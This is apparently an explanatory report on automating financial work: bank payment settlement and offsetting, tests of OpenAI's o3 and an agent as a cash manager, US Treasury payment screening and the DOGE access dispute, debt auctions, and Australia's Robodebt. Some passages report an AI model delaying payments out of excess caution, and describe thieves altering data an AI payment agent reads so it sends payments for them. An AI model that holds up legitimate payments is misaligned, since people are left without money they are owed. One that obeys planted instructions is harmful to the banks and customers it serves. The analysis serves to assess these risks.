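Silicon Valley Bank would have been a hard case for most triggers. Its reported capital was above average, its credit ratings were stable until March 8, and only one of 24 stock analysts recommended selling. A trigger based on paper losses would have gone off in 2022, but it would also have gone off at many banks that survived, because interest rates had risen for all of them. A trigger based on withdrawals would have gone off only on March 9, when the bank had too little collateral ready to borrow against.

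Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed a way around this last problem in *The End of Alchemy* (2016). The central bank would inspect each bank's assets in calm times and announce how much it would lend against them. Every bank would have to keep enough cash and pledged assets to cover all the deposits and short-term debt that could run. A program could then handle lending in a crisis, because it would only need to do arithmetic.

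If the Fed had agreed to lend the full market value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds and half the value of its loans, the bank could have borrowed about $140 billion, by a rough calculation from the year-end figures. It had deposits of about $175 billion, and its cash would not have closed the gap, so it would have had to change its business long before the run. Officials would still have to set the discounts on the collateral, and if they set them too low, the central bank would bear the losses.

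## Managing cash and settling payments between banks

King's scheme would have banks pledge assets in advance for a possible crisis. Banks already pledge assets to the central bank on ordinary mornings, because they need reserves to make the day's payments. CHAPS, the British system for large payments, handled about 212,000 payments worth £389 billion a day in November 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*. The banks' cash managers make most of the decisions left to people, choosing how much to set aside in reserves and when to send each payment.

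### Why banks wait

In an RTGS system, a payment has to wait if the payer's balance is too small to cover it. Older systems added up what the banks owed one another and settled the differences in the evening. That took much less money, but if a bank failed during the day, the operator might have to unwind its payments, leaving other banks short. Three central banks had an RTGS system by 1985, and 93 had one by the end of 2006, according to *Intraday Liquidity Management* (Bech, 2008).

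The added safety ties up money. Suppose a bank sends 60 at nine o'clock, receives 50 at ten, sends 30 at eleven and receives 40 at noon. It ends the morning even, but it needs 60 of its own reserves to make the first payment. If it held that payment until the 50 came in, it would need only 40.

Banks reuse the money they receive to make their own payments. Before April 2013, the CHAPS banks needed about £21 billion of their own funds on an average day to make payments of around £280 billion, or about £13 of payments for each pound, according to figures in the Bank of England's *How has the Liquidity Saving Mechanism reduced banks' intraday liquidity costs* (2014).

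A bank can borrow reserves for the day from the central bank, but it must pledge securities that it could have used elsewhere. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators made this more expensive by requiring banks to hold enough assets to cover both their emergency buffer and their daily payments. Banks had previously counted the same assets toward both.

Delaying payments is also risky for a bank. A customer whose house purchase is held up may switch banks, and if the bank's computers fail, the payments it has held back are stuck. Operators therefore push banks to pay early. In 2014 CHAPS banks had to send half of their payments by value before noon and 85 percent before 3 p.m., averaged over a month. According to Bech, the Swiss system charged more for payments made later in the day.

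### Gridlock and offsetting

Suppose bank A owes B 10, B owes C 9, C owes A 8, and each holds 2. No bank can pay until it receives the payment it is owed. If the system settles all three payments at the same time, no bank's balance falls below zero.

| Bank | Starts with | Sends | Receives | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Without offsetting, at least one bank has to borrow. The cheapest way is for C to borrow 6 and pay A, so that A can pay B and B can then pay C.

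Real queues are longer, and settling the whole queue at once may leave some bank short of funds. Suppose A also owes 4 to C, queued behind the 10. An offsetting program can deal with this as follows.

1. It works out every bank's balance as if the whole queue had settled. A would have 2 − 14 + 8 = −4.
2. It removes the last payment in the queue of any bank that falls below zero. Here that is A's payment of 4.
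3. It recalculates the balances and repeats step 2 until no bank is below zero. A now has 0, and B and C have 3 each.
4. It settles everything left and keeps the removed payments for the next attempt.

If banks must pay in queue order, the program never removes a payment that it could have settled, because step 1 credits each bank with everything it might receive. Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank (2001), says its algorithm always finds the best solution, favors no bank, and runs fast enough not to slow settlement. Bech and Soramäki (2001), in *Gridlock Resolution in Interbank Payment Systems*, tested an algorithm on actual Danish and Finnish payments and found that it shortened the queues.

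The Bank of England added offsetting to CHAPS in April 2013. By the following spring, the banks needed about 20 percent, or £4 billion, less of their own money. The Bank's earlier simulations had suggested that the reduction could reach around 30 percent. Estimates for similar programs were 15 percent in Japan and 20 percent in Korea. The British figure compares the months before and after the change, so other changes in the banks' behavior could account for part of it.

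Saving reserves matters less when they are plentiful. Seaward (2016) wrote in *Saving Liquidity in a Liquidity-abundant World* that quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds with newly created reserves, had left CHAPS banks with so much money that they had little reason to economize. Many of the payments that use the most reserves also have fixed times, so banks can't move them to match incoming payments.

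### How Canadian banks used their offsetting program

Canada's Lynx system opened on August 30, 2021, with two separate payment streams. One has an offsetting program called Gridlock Buster, which handles a payment only if the sender lacks the money to make it immediately, so a bank can't choose to queue a payment and wait for a match.

At first Gridlock Buster had almost no queued payments to offset. The Bank of Canada's bond purchases had left the banks with large balances, and every morning it paid those balances into the payment stream that the program handles. On September 16 all the major banks moved most of their money out of that stream. Payments began to queue, and the program offset them against each other. Garratt, Lu and Tian (2023), in *How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity*, calculate that the system then ran on about 76 percent less money, with a delay of about 30 minutes.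 In conversations, the banks' cash managers largely confirmed that the motive was to save liquidity.

The cash managers worked out together, in 17 days, how to get something the rules didn't offer them. A program doing their job would need to notice such an opportunity and expect the other banks to join in. Garratt and colleagues conclude that system designers should simply let banks queue payments when they want to.

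### A language model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, in the role of the cash manager. The model only gave advice, which is Level 2 on the five-level scale. They ran each of three short scenarios ten times, with a new session for every run.

| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next period. | Delay both | 10 of 10 |
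| The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 this period and a 50 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next. | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose its opening reserves for a day of three periods. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

They then varied the scenario with two $1 payments. The model still delayed both in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5 percent, in nine runs at 0.25 percent and in seven at 0.1 percent. Replacing "urgent" with "important", or raising the amounts to billions, did not change the results.

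Aldasoro and Desai take this as evidence of stable, prudent behavior, but the model should probably have changed its answer sooner. Holding back the two small payments delays $2 for certain. At a 0.5 percent risk, sending them delays an expected five cents of urgent payment, so holding them back is worthwhile only if delaying an urgent dollar is about 40 times as harmful as delaying an ordinary one. At a 50 percent risk, it is worthwhile even if the two delays are equally harmful. The prompt didn't specify how harmful either delay would be, so the model might have been right throughout, but its answers did not track the odds very closely.

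Sending the $1 payment and holding the $2 payment was a small mistake. If the bank sends $1, it will have $11 if the expected $2 arrives and $9 if it doesn't. If it sends $2, it will have $10 or $8. Either way, it can make the urgent payment only if the expected $2 arrives, so sending $2 is equally safe and settles twice as much. Aldasoro and Desai concede that the answer was "not fully optimal". The model also proposed holding the $2 payment until the bank knew whether the incoming money had arrived. If the bank then sent the $2 payment, it would be left with $9 and couldn't make the urgent payment.

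The scenario about opening reserves includes costs, so the answer can be checked. Setting money aside costs the bank 1.5 percent. In the first period, it has a $5 payment to make, which costs 1 percent to delay, and a 99 percent chance of receiving $5. In the second, it has a 90 percent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment, which costs 1.5 percent to delay, and again a 99 percent chance of receiving $5. In the third, it must make any remaining payments, borrowing if necessary at a rate above 1.5 percent. The table assumes that the bank borrows at 2 percent and can't split a payment.

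| Set aside at the start | Expected cost if incoming money is usable at once | Expected cost if it is usable only in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.23 | $0.28 |
| $5 | $0.08 | $0.21 |
| $10 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

If the bank can use incoming money at once, setting aside $5, as the model usually did, is cheapest. The $5 covers the first payment, and the two receipts add up to exactly the $10 needed for the urgent payment. If the bank has to wait a period, the last $5 arrives too late, the urgent payment is delayed, and setting aside $10 is cheapest. The prompt described the money as arriving "in the same period" and available for reuse, which suggests the bank can use it at once. In the runs where the model did not choose $5, it set aside more.

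The published summary of the model's reasoning contains an error that happened not to matter. The error was to count the bank as having to borrow only if both incoming payments failed, which was given a 0.045 percent chance. But one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short, and the chance of that happening along with an urgent payment is about 1.8 percent.

Aldasoro and Desai also tested ChatGPT's agent mode, which can operate a web browser, on an online form with multiple-choice questions. Some questions repeated the earlier kinds of tradeoff. Others described suspicious instructions, such as several transfers of $50 million from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed and submitted the form without help, and it tended to ask for a human when a payment looked like fraud or an operational error. That is reassuring, but the form listed "verify"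 and "flag" among the choices, hints that a real payment queue lacks. The test also didn't measure how often the agent would hold up legitimate payments.

These are toy scenarios with two or three payments, whereas a bank has hundreds. Each involves one agent that considers only its own costs, and the other banks appear as fixed probabilities. No live system was involved. In their summary for policymakers, Aldasoro and Desai recommend starting with non-urgent payments, with people in the loop, audit logs and a fallback procedure. They also want simulations with many agents before any system-wide use.

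### Learning the job by trial and error

Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents against each other. Each agent represented a bank and chose how much of its collateral to turn into reserves at the start of the day. A dollar of opening reserves cost 0.1, a dollar delayed for one period cost 0.2, and a dollar borrowed at the end of the day cost 0.4. The agents had no information about incoming payments from the other bank, or even about its existence, and learned only from the day's total cost.

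In a two-period test, the right amount for each bank to set aside was known. Bank B had to send 0.15 in the first period and 0.05 in the second, as fractions of its collateral, and bank A had to send only 0.15, in the second. B would receive nothing in time to cover its payments, so it had to set aside the full 0.20. A could pay with the 0.15 it received from B, so it needed to set aside nothing. Both agents came close to these amounts within 50 simulated days.

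Castro and colleagues then used twelve hourly periods and the actual payments between two Canadian banks on 380 business days in 2018 and 2019. Both agents at first set aside about half of their collateral and learned to use less. But after 100 simulated days they still hadn't converged on a single amount, probably because each was adjusting to another agent that kept changing. The agent with fewer payments to make also learned to delay payments when the cost of delay was low enough.

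The two experiments cover different parts of a cash manager's job. The trained agents could split any payment and send whatever part they could afford, so they never had a reason to save up for a large one, which was o3's main difficulty. Training also requires a number for every cost, but the cost of delay depends on contracts between banks and their customers that outsiders can't see. A language model can answer without this training or those numbers, but then nobody can tell what costs it has assumed.

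### Careful agents can delay one another

Suppose two banks both follow o3's advice. Each has $10, owes the other bank two $1 payments, and might have to make an urgent $10 payment next period. If both send their payments now, each receives $2 and still has $10. But each agent has information only about its own bank's position, so both banks delay their payments.

*The intraday liquidity management game* (Bech and Garratt, 2003) analyzed this kind of problem, and Bech later explained it for a wider audience. Two banks each owe the other $1 and can pay in the morning or the afternoon. In the table, borrowing a dollar of reserves for half a day costs 5 cents, and delaying a payment by half a day costs 2 cents.

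| How the central bank lends during the day | Both pay in the morning | Only one pays in the morning | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against collateral | 5 each | 10 for the early bank, 2 for the other | 7 each |
| For a fee on overdrafts at noon and in the evening | 0 each | 5 for the early bank, 2 for the other | 2 each |
| Against collateral, with offsetting in the morning | 0 each | 10 for the early bank, 2 for the other | 7 each |

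When the central bank lends against collateral, waiting costs a bank less whatever the other bank does. It costs 2 cents instead of 5 if the other bank pays early, and 7 instead of 10 if it doesn't. Both banks therefore wait, which costs each of them 7 cents, although it would have cost each only 5 if both had paid early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

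When overdrafts carry a fee, a bank does best to pay in the morning if the other bank does too, because the two payments cancel out before the central bank checks the accounts at noon. But a bank that thinks the other is equally likely to pay early or late expects to lose 2.5 cents by paying early and is certain to lose 2 cents by waiting, so a cautious bank waits. The caution that looked prudent in o3's answers could slow the whole system if every bank's agent shared it.

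Offsetting has a similar effect on banks that borrow against collateral. It removes the advantage of waiting when the other bank pays early, but it can't make that bank do so. The Bank of England designed its CHAPS program partly to encourage earlier payment.

Copies of one model would tend to choose alike, so they would probably avoid the costly case in which only one pays early, but they could still all wait. Nobody has yet tested whether language models in this game would find the cheap outcome, as the Canadian cash managers did. Even among people, the habit of paying early can fail. Garratt and colleagues recount from earlier research that it broke down on Fedwire on September 11, 2001, and again after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. A rule such as the one requiring half of all payments by noon would apply equally whether people or agents managed a bank's payments.

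### Outages and attacks

A bank whose computers fail may still receive money while being unable to send any. If other banks keep paying it, they drain the system of reserves. The damage depends on how closely those banks watch their outgoing payments, so Merrouche and Schanz (2009), in *Banks' intraday liquidity management during operational outages*, studied how CHAPS banks behave in this situation. The $5 answer in Aldasoro and Desai's scenario relies on two receipts that are each 99 percent likely. If both were due from one bank and its systems failed, neither would arrive. An agent would need to learn of the failure quickly and stop using the 99 percent estimates.

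On February 27, 2025, a hardware fault shut down T2, which settles large payments in euros, for much of the working day. Operators first looked for the fault in the database, which delayed the repair, and some people received their wages and pensions late. The software had handled routine settlement well, but people had to diagnose the failure, a task that comes up too rarely for them to get much practice. By 2014 the Bank of England had arranged for the messaging company SWIFT to host a third settlement system in case the Bank's main and standby sites both failed.

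A settlement system will carry out any valid order from a bank, so thieves can steal money by breaking into a bank's computers instead of the system itself. In February 2016 thieves used the computers of Bangladesh's central bank to send the New York Fed 35 payment orders worth nearly $1 billion. The orders looked genuine, and the Fed paid out $101 million before checks held up the rest. About $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared into casinos.

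An AI agent that can make payments would give thieves another target. They could alter the queue data or messages it reads so that it sends payment orders for them. Aldasoro and Desai mention cyber vulnerabilities among the risks but didn't test for them.

The $50 million transfers that the agent flagged were easy to spot because they were at least ten times the client's usual size. A thief who knew the client's habits could send a long series of $4 million transfers instead. A daily limit for each client, enforced by a separate program that the agent can't change, would cap the loss even if the agent flagged none of them.

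## The US Treasury's payments and debt auctions

Software does nearly all the work when the US Treasury pays the federal government's bills and auctions its debt. But officials decide how much to borrow at each maturity, from a few weeks to 30 years, and no formula determines the amounts.

### One payment, from agency to recipient

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes payments for more than 250 federal bodies, including monthly benefits from the Department of Veterans Affairs to disabled veterans. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it made 1.33 billion payments worth $6.02 trillion, or 88.1 percent of all federal payments, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

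| Step | Who performs it | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| The department decides that she qualifies, and for how much | Staff and software | The department |
| The bureau validates the department's payment file and screens the payees | Software | The bureau, for running the checks |
| An officer at the department reviews any warnings and certifies the file | A person | The certifying officer, personally |
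| The bureau sends the certified payments to the Federal Reserve | Software | The Treasury's disbursing officer, for paying what the file says |
| The Federal Reserve moves reserves to her bank, which credits her account | Software | The bank, for crediting the right account |

Most of the legal responsibility falls on the certifying officer in the third row. Under a 1941 law, an officer who certifies an illegal or incorrect payment may have to repay it personally, although the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can excuse an officer who took reasonable care. The disbursing officer mainly has to confirm that someone with authority certified the file and then make the payments it lists.

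The bureau reports that it made 100 percent of its payments accurately and on time in 2025, measured against what the agencies had certified. By this measure, a payment to a veteran who has died counts as accurate if the department certified it. Agencies estimated that they made $186 billion in improper payments that year, meaning payments that they should not have made or that were for the wrong amount, according to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026).

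### Checking payees against lists

The bureau's main screening service, Do Not Pay, checks payees against data on people who have died, ineligible organizations and invalid bank accounts. For years few agencies used it fully. In fiscal 2024 only 4 percent of federal programs had completed the legal steps for access to all its databases, according to the Treasury official Renata Miskell (*Statement of Renata Miskell*, 2026). By the end of September 2026 about 99 percent of programs had access, according to Cohen (*Treasury says it screened 1.1 billion federal payments worth $3.7 trillion*).

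In early 2025, the bureau responded to a match by warning the agency, which then decided whether to certify the payment anyway. An executive order of March 2025 instead directs the Treasury's chief disbursing officer to return payments that fail certain checks, such as whether the payee is alive and whether the bank account is open.

In fiscal 2026 the Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion payments and returned about 13,500, worth $175 million, because the payee appeared to be dead, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Screens 1.1 Billion Payments to Catch Errors Early*. That is about one payment in 80,000. With so few true cases, even a very accurate list produces a noticeable share of false alarms. If the check wrongly matched one living person in a million, about 1,100 of the 13,500 returned payments would have been for living people.

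The death records include some living people. The Social Security Administration has said less than a third of 1 percent of the death reports it receives are wrong, but with about 3 million deaths a year, that could still mean several thousand people. The agency reviews each returned payment, so a mistake should cause a delay rather than a permanent loss. A delay is less harmful than Australia's automated debt claims were, but a veteran who depends on the $1,800 could miss her rent. *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, the Treasury Department's announcement of the new check, gives the number of matches but not how many of those payees the agencies then found to be alive.

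### Catching altered checks

Paper checks need other methods because the fraud happens after the agency has certified a correct payment. A thief steals a check from the mail, washes off the payee's name with chemicals and writes in another. Banks could already ask the Treasury to confirm a check's number, date and amount, but these stay the same on a washed check. The Treasury began letting banks confirm the payee's name too in November 2024, according to Federal News Network's *The quiet revolution in federal payment integrity* (2026).

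The Treasury also uses machine learning to identify suspicious checks in near real time, so it can reclaim the money from banks sooner. Miskell says that it prevented and recovered over $1.9 billion in check fraud in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. Machine learning is better suited to detecting check fraud than to benefits, because a false alarm first affects a bank, which can contest it.

### Counting what the screening saved

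The amount of fraud and payment errors that the Treasury counted as prevented or recovered rose from $652.7 million in fiscal 2023 to over $4 billion in 2024, Government Executive (2024) reported. Machine learning accounted for $1 billion of the 2024 total, all of it recovered from check fraud, according to a breakdown in CDO Magazine, though press coverage often credited AI with the increase. Another $2.5 billion came from "identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions", $500 million from wider screening and $180 million from changes to the payment schedule.

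Other accounts of the same work give different totals. The Service to America Medals award citation, *Renata Miskell, Linda Chero and the Payment Integrity Team*, puts the 2024 figure at $7 billion. For 2025, the bureau's budget document reports $11.5 billion prevented or recovered. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Do Not Pay* page says the bureau helped agencies "prevent, detect, and recover" $11.7 billion in potential fraud and improper payments, a total that includes detection, which doesn't by itself bring money back. The budget document also counts 1.2 million improper payments prevented or recovered in 2025, the same number as in 2024, but its table lists the 2025 counts as pending.

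Recovered money is easy to verify because a bank has returned it, while "prevented" money depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. For example, the government saves nothing if an agency corrects an account number and pays the same person a week later.

Checking for deaths can't reduce the $186 billion by much. Death-related overpayments came to $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compared with $80.2 billion linked to underreported finances and $68.9 billion linked to employment status. Do Not Pay has lacked the data to check finances or employment status. Miskell wants Congress to let it run yes-or-no checks against tax records, such as whether a person's income was below a given limit in a given year. This would keep tax returns private, and it would move part of the judgment about who qualifies from the agency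 to the Treasury's central system.

### The dispute over access in 2025

In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary body associated with Elon Musk, and ordered agencies to give it full access to their unclassified systems. The Treasury hired two members of the DOGE team. Their projects included studying how payments flowed and identifying foreign aid payments for the State Department to review, according to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026).

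Marko Elez, a software engineer who had worked at Elon Musk's companies, received direct access to view, copy and print data in three systems at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. For about a day he could also change data in one of them, the Secure Payment System, where agencies certify their payments. His access request had been amended several times, and a confused administrator granted the "read/write" access listed in its last entry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no evidence that Elez changed anything, and officials don't think he knew that he could. He sent unencrypted payment information to another agency without approval. GAO judged that the bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 security controls it examined.

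The team's leader, Thomas Krause, had no account of his own. He watched over staff members' shoulders as they opened systems, which left no log under his name, so the bureau couldn't give GAO a full list of what he saw. Krause was also chief executive of a large software company. Judge Jeannette Vargas (2025) writes in *New York v. Trump* that on February 13 he took over the duties of the Treasury official who oversees the bureau. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden write in their *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026) that David Lebryk, the department's top career official, had resisted requests for access from Trump's transition team before losing his post.

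Several courts then considered the access:

- On February 8, 2025, a judge in New York blocked it in a suit by 19 states and ordered the destruction of any downloaded data (TRT World's *US judge blocks Musk's DOGE from accessing Treasury payment systems*).
- On February 21 Vargas continued the ban, because the Treasury had not adequately protected the states' bank details. She declined to forbid the team from building automated processes to halt payments.
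- In May she let four team members in after the Treasury had introduced training and vetting, and no longer required her permission for others (94.7 Buck FM's *Judge allows DOGE to access sensitive Treasury payment systems*).
- In March 2026 a judge in Washington ruled for the Treasury in a suit by retirees and unions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* (2026) holds that sharing records with the department's own employees was not a "final agency action", the kind that courts can review.
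- On September 23, 2026, Vargas dismissed the states' suit. DOGE had expired in July, so there was no access left to stop.

In July 2026 a judge in Virginia refused to dismiss a privacy suit against the Treasury and the government's personnel office over DOGE's access to their data, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access to Treasury, OPM data*. In October another New York judge ruled that the personnel office had broken privacy law by giving DOGE similar access to its records, and did not accept that DOGE's expiry had ended the matter, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. No court has made a final ruling on whether DOGE's access to Treasury data broke privacy law.

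### Whoever writes the list

The states had also challenged a process that the DOGE team developed to flag payments that might conflict with the administration's policy. That claim failed too, according to *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState. Vargas noted that the executive can't withhold money that Congress has appropriated just because it prefers another policy, but that flagging a payment for review doesn't withhold it. The states had not identified any payment that the process had canceled, or any money owed to them that it had frozen.

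A program that rejects payments to dead people could also reject payments to organizations a president dislikes if someone gave it a different list. An official who wanted to stop a type of payment across the government used to need the cooperation of certifying officers in hundreds of agencies, each with their own legal duties. With a central filter, the official only has to change one list, which applies to 88 percent of federal payments.

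Personal liability discourages a certifying officer from approving a wrong payment, but no equivalent rule makes an official liable for delaying a correct one. Courts intervene only after a payment has stopped, and only for someone who can show why it stopped. A charity whose grant arrives three weeks late may never learn whether a policy filter, a match with death records or a typing error caused the delay.

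There are still good reasons to centralize. GovCIO Media's *Treasury Expands Data Analytics to Combat Fraud, Improper Payments* quotes the bureau's Justin Marsico as saying that under the old model each agency was "essentially on their own" in protecting its funds. One well-run check can correct the same mistake in every agency. Some fairly inexpensive rules could limit the power to change that check. A second official in another agency would approve each new list, GAO would receive a copy of the log, and payees would get the reason and legal basis for any returned payment. The log would have to cover people who give instructions as well as those who type them, or it would omit somebody in Krause's position.

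### A debt auction

The bureau held 445 auctions in fiscal 2025 and sold $30.15 trillion of securities, equal to about 80% of the $37.6 trillion public debt. Sales were this large because much of the borrowing is in bills that mature within weeks or months, and the Treasury has to keep replacing them.

Suppose the Treasury offers $40 billion of ten-year notes. Small investors ask for $1 billion at whatever yield the auction produces, and they get all of it. That leaves $39 billion for competitive bidders, who each state an amount and the lowest yield they will take.

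| Bidder | Amount sought | Yield asked | Amount won | Yield received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | 4.20% | $10 billion | 4.27% |
| B | $12 billion | 4.22% | $12 billion | 4.27% |
| C | $15 billion | 4.25% | $15 billion | 4.27% |
| D | $6 billion | 4.27% | $1.2 billion | 4.27% |
| E | $4 billion | 4.27% | $0.8 billion | 4.27% |
| F | $5 billion | 4.30% | None | – |

The program accepts the lowest yields first. After it fills the bids from A, B and C, $2 billion of debt is left to sell. D and E together bid for $10 billion at the next-lowest yield, so each gets a fifth of its bid. Because this is a uniform-price auction, every winner receives 4.27 percent, the highest yield the Treasury had to accept.

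The Treasury used to pay each winner the yield that winner had bid. On these bids, that would cost about 4.23 percent on average, less than under a uniform price, but bidders would bid differently under that rule. A would ask for more than 4.20 percent if it feared getting a lower yield than everyone else. Milton Friedman recommended a uniform price in 1959, and the Treasury adopted it for all its auctions in 1998 after trying it on two maturities.

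Clearing the auction takes no judgment, and in 2025 the bureau released every result accurately and on schedule. Bidders can still cheat in ways that a ranking program won't detect. No bidder may win more than 35 percent of an issue, and in 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers evaded the limit by bidding in the names of customers who hadn't authorized the bids.

AI bidders might be able to raise yields without breaking a rule. If A sought its last $2 billion at 4.30 percent instead of 4.20, that bid might push up the yield on the $8 billion it was sure to win. In this example, an increase of 0.03 percentage points would cost taxpayers $12 million a year for ten years. The economist Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that bidders in such auctions can keep the price low without agreeing to do so. The auctions are well suited to reinforcement learning because there are hundreds a year, with quick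 results and a clear score. Competition from many bidders is the main defense, and it would weaken if most of them used similar software.

### Choosing the maturities

Short-term debt is usually cheaper, but the government has to renew it at whatever rate prevails later. Suppose the government needs to borrow $100 billion for two years. A two-year note costs 4.2 percent a year. A one-year bill costs 4 percent now, and renewing it will cost 5.5 percent if the economy booms and 2.5 percent if it slumps. Both outcomes are equally likely. Before interest, next year's deficit will be $50 billion in a boom and $60 billion in a slump.

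| Choice | Interest over two years (boom / slump) | Next year's deficit (boom / slump) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year note | $8.4 billion / $8.4 billion | $54.2 billion / $64.2 billion |
| One-year bill, renewed | $9.5 billion / $6.5 billion | $55.5 billion / $62.5 billion |

The bill is $0.4 billion cheaper on average. Its interest cost is less predictable, but it makes the deficit more predictable because interest falls when tax receipts do. If the slump came with high inflation and a rate of 5.5 percent, the bill would make the deficit less predictable. The best maturity depends on which risk the Treasury wants to reduce and which kind of recession it expects.

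The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, made up of senior people from banks and investment firms, advises the Treasury on its borrowing every quarter. In 2018, Terry Belton, Brian Sack and colleagues published a model that grew out of the committee's work. It simulates many possible paths for unemployment, inflation and the neutral rate, r*, and sets the policy rate using a rule similar to the Taylor rule. It then adds a term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long-term debt, to get rates at every maturity. For each mix of borrowing, the model calculates the average cost and how much the cost or the deficit varies. The results tended to favor notes with maturities of roughly two to five years.

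The term premium, like r*, can only be estimated. The model supports decisions (Level 2 on the five-level scale), and officials can and do depart from it. Around 2020 the committee suggested keeping bills at about 15 to 20 percent of the debt. Before he became Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent criticized his predecessor, Janet Yellen, for relying too heavily on bills, but in office he kept note and bond auction sizes steady through 2025 and relied on bills himself.

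The mix of short- and long-term debt also affects the rest of the economy. Stephen Miran and Nouriel Roubini argued in 2024 that Yellen's shift toward bills had held down long-term rates and stimulated the economy about as much as a one-point cut in the policy rate. The Treasury denied that this was its aim. A program told only to minimize interest costs could have the same effect without anyone intending it, and might work against the Fed. It might also keep changing the mix to get low rates, but investors charge more when they can't predict supply, which is why the Treasury announces its plans each quarter.

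### AI plans and fewer staff

The bureau's budget request for fiscal 2027 mentions "AI-enabled capabilities where appropriate" for improving services and decisions, but it does not propose AI agents that would certify payments or choose maturities. The bureau had deployed 92 of what it calls high-value analytics uses by 2025, up from 28 a year earlier. It is now dropping that measure.

Staff cuts may lead to more automation than any AI strategy. The bureau expects the equivalent of 1,282 full-time staff in 2026, down from 1,689 in 2025. It says the departures have raised operational risk and that it has responded partly by automating work. In payments, the staff funded by its regular budget fell from 496 to 329, and the bureau is asking Congress for money to bring that back to 361.

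## Australia's automated debt claims against benefit recipients

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's benefits agency demanded money back from people whose records didn't match their tax data, mostly without an official checking why. By contrast, when the US Treasury's screening returns a payment, staff at the agency that ordered it review the case. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, used a short formula and no AI. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

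A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of how the scheme worked and why it continued for so long.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, because it is meant to help people when they need it. But employers could report a single total for the financial year to the tax office. The program divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often all 26 fortnights of the year. It then calculated the benefit due on that income and treated anything the person had received above that amount as a debt.

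Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only when she is out of work. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received, correctly | A$0 | A$500 |
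| Earnings according to the program | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on those earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the program calculates a debt of A$5,850. The agency also added a 10 percent penalty to debts, which brings the claim to A$6,435, nearly all of the A$6,500 in benefits she received that year.

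Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and it would have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of the job. But people who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used on. It could also miss real overpayments. Someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is due A$950 in benefits over the four weeks, but averaging gives A$1,000.

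### What the program replaced

The agency had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but only to choose which files to examine. Officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The agency could claim a debt only after these checks. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 notices a week.

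At that volume the agency stopped using officers and employers' records to check claims, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. They received a letter with a total and a period, and had to explain any discrepancy online, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The agency's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. The designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letter so that people would use the website.

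If a recipient didn't reply, the program averaged their income. The agency knew from trials in 2015 that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so it could expect to base most claims on averaging. By January 27, 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

Replying could be just as costly. The woman in the example might see her employer's name and A$26,000 for the year, both correct, and confirm them. The program would then average the A$26,000 without any warning on the screen. The debt notice that followed didn't explain the calculation either.

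The agency collected on its claims by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors, and it could also take money from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The Federal Court judge noted many documented cases in which a death was connected to one of these claims.

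### Five years of warnings

Two departments shared responsibility. Human Services ran the payments, and Social Services was in charge of benefit policy and the law behind it.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
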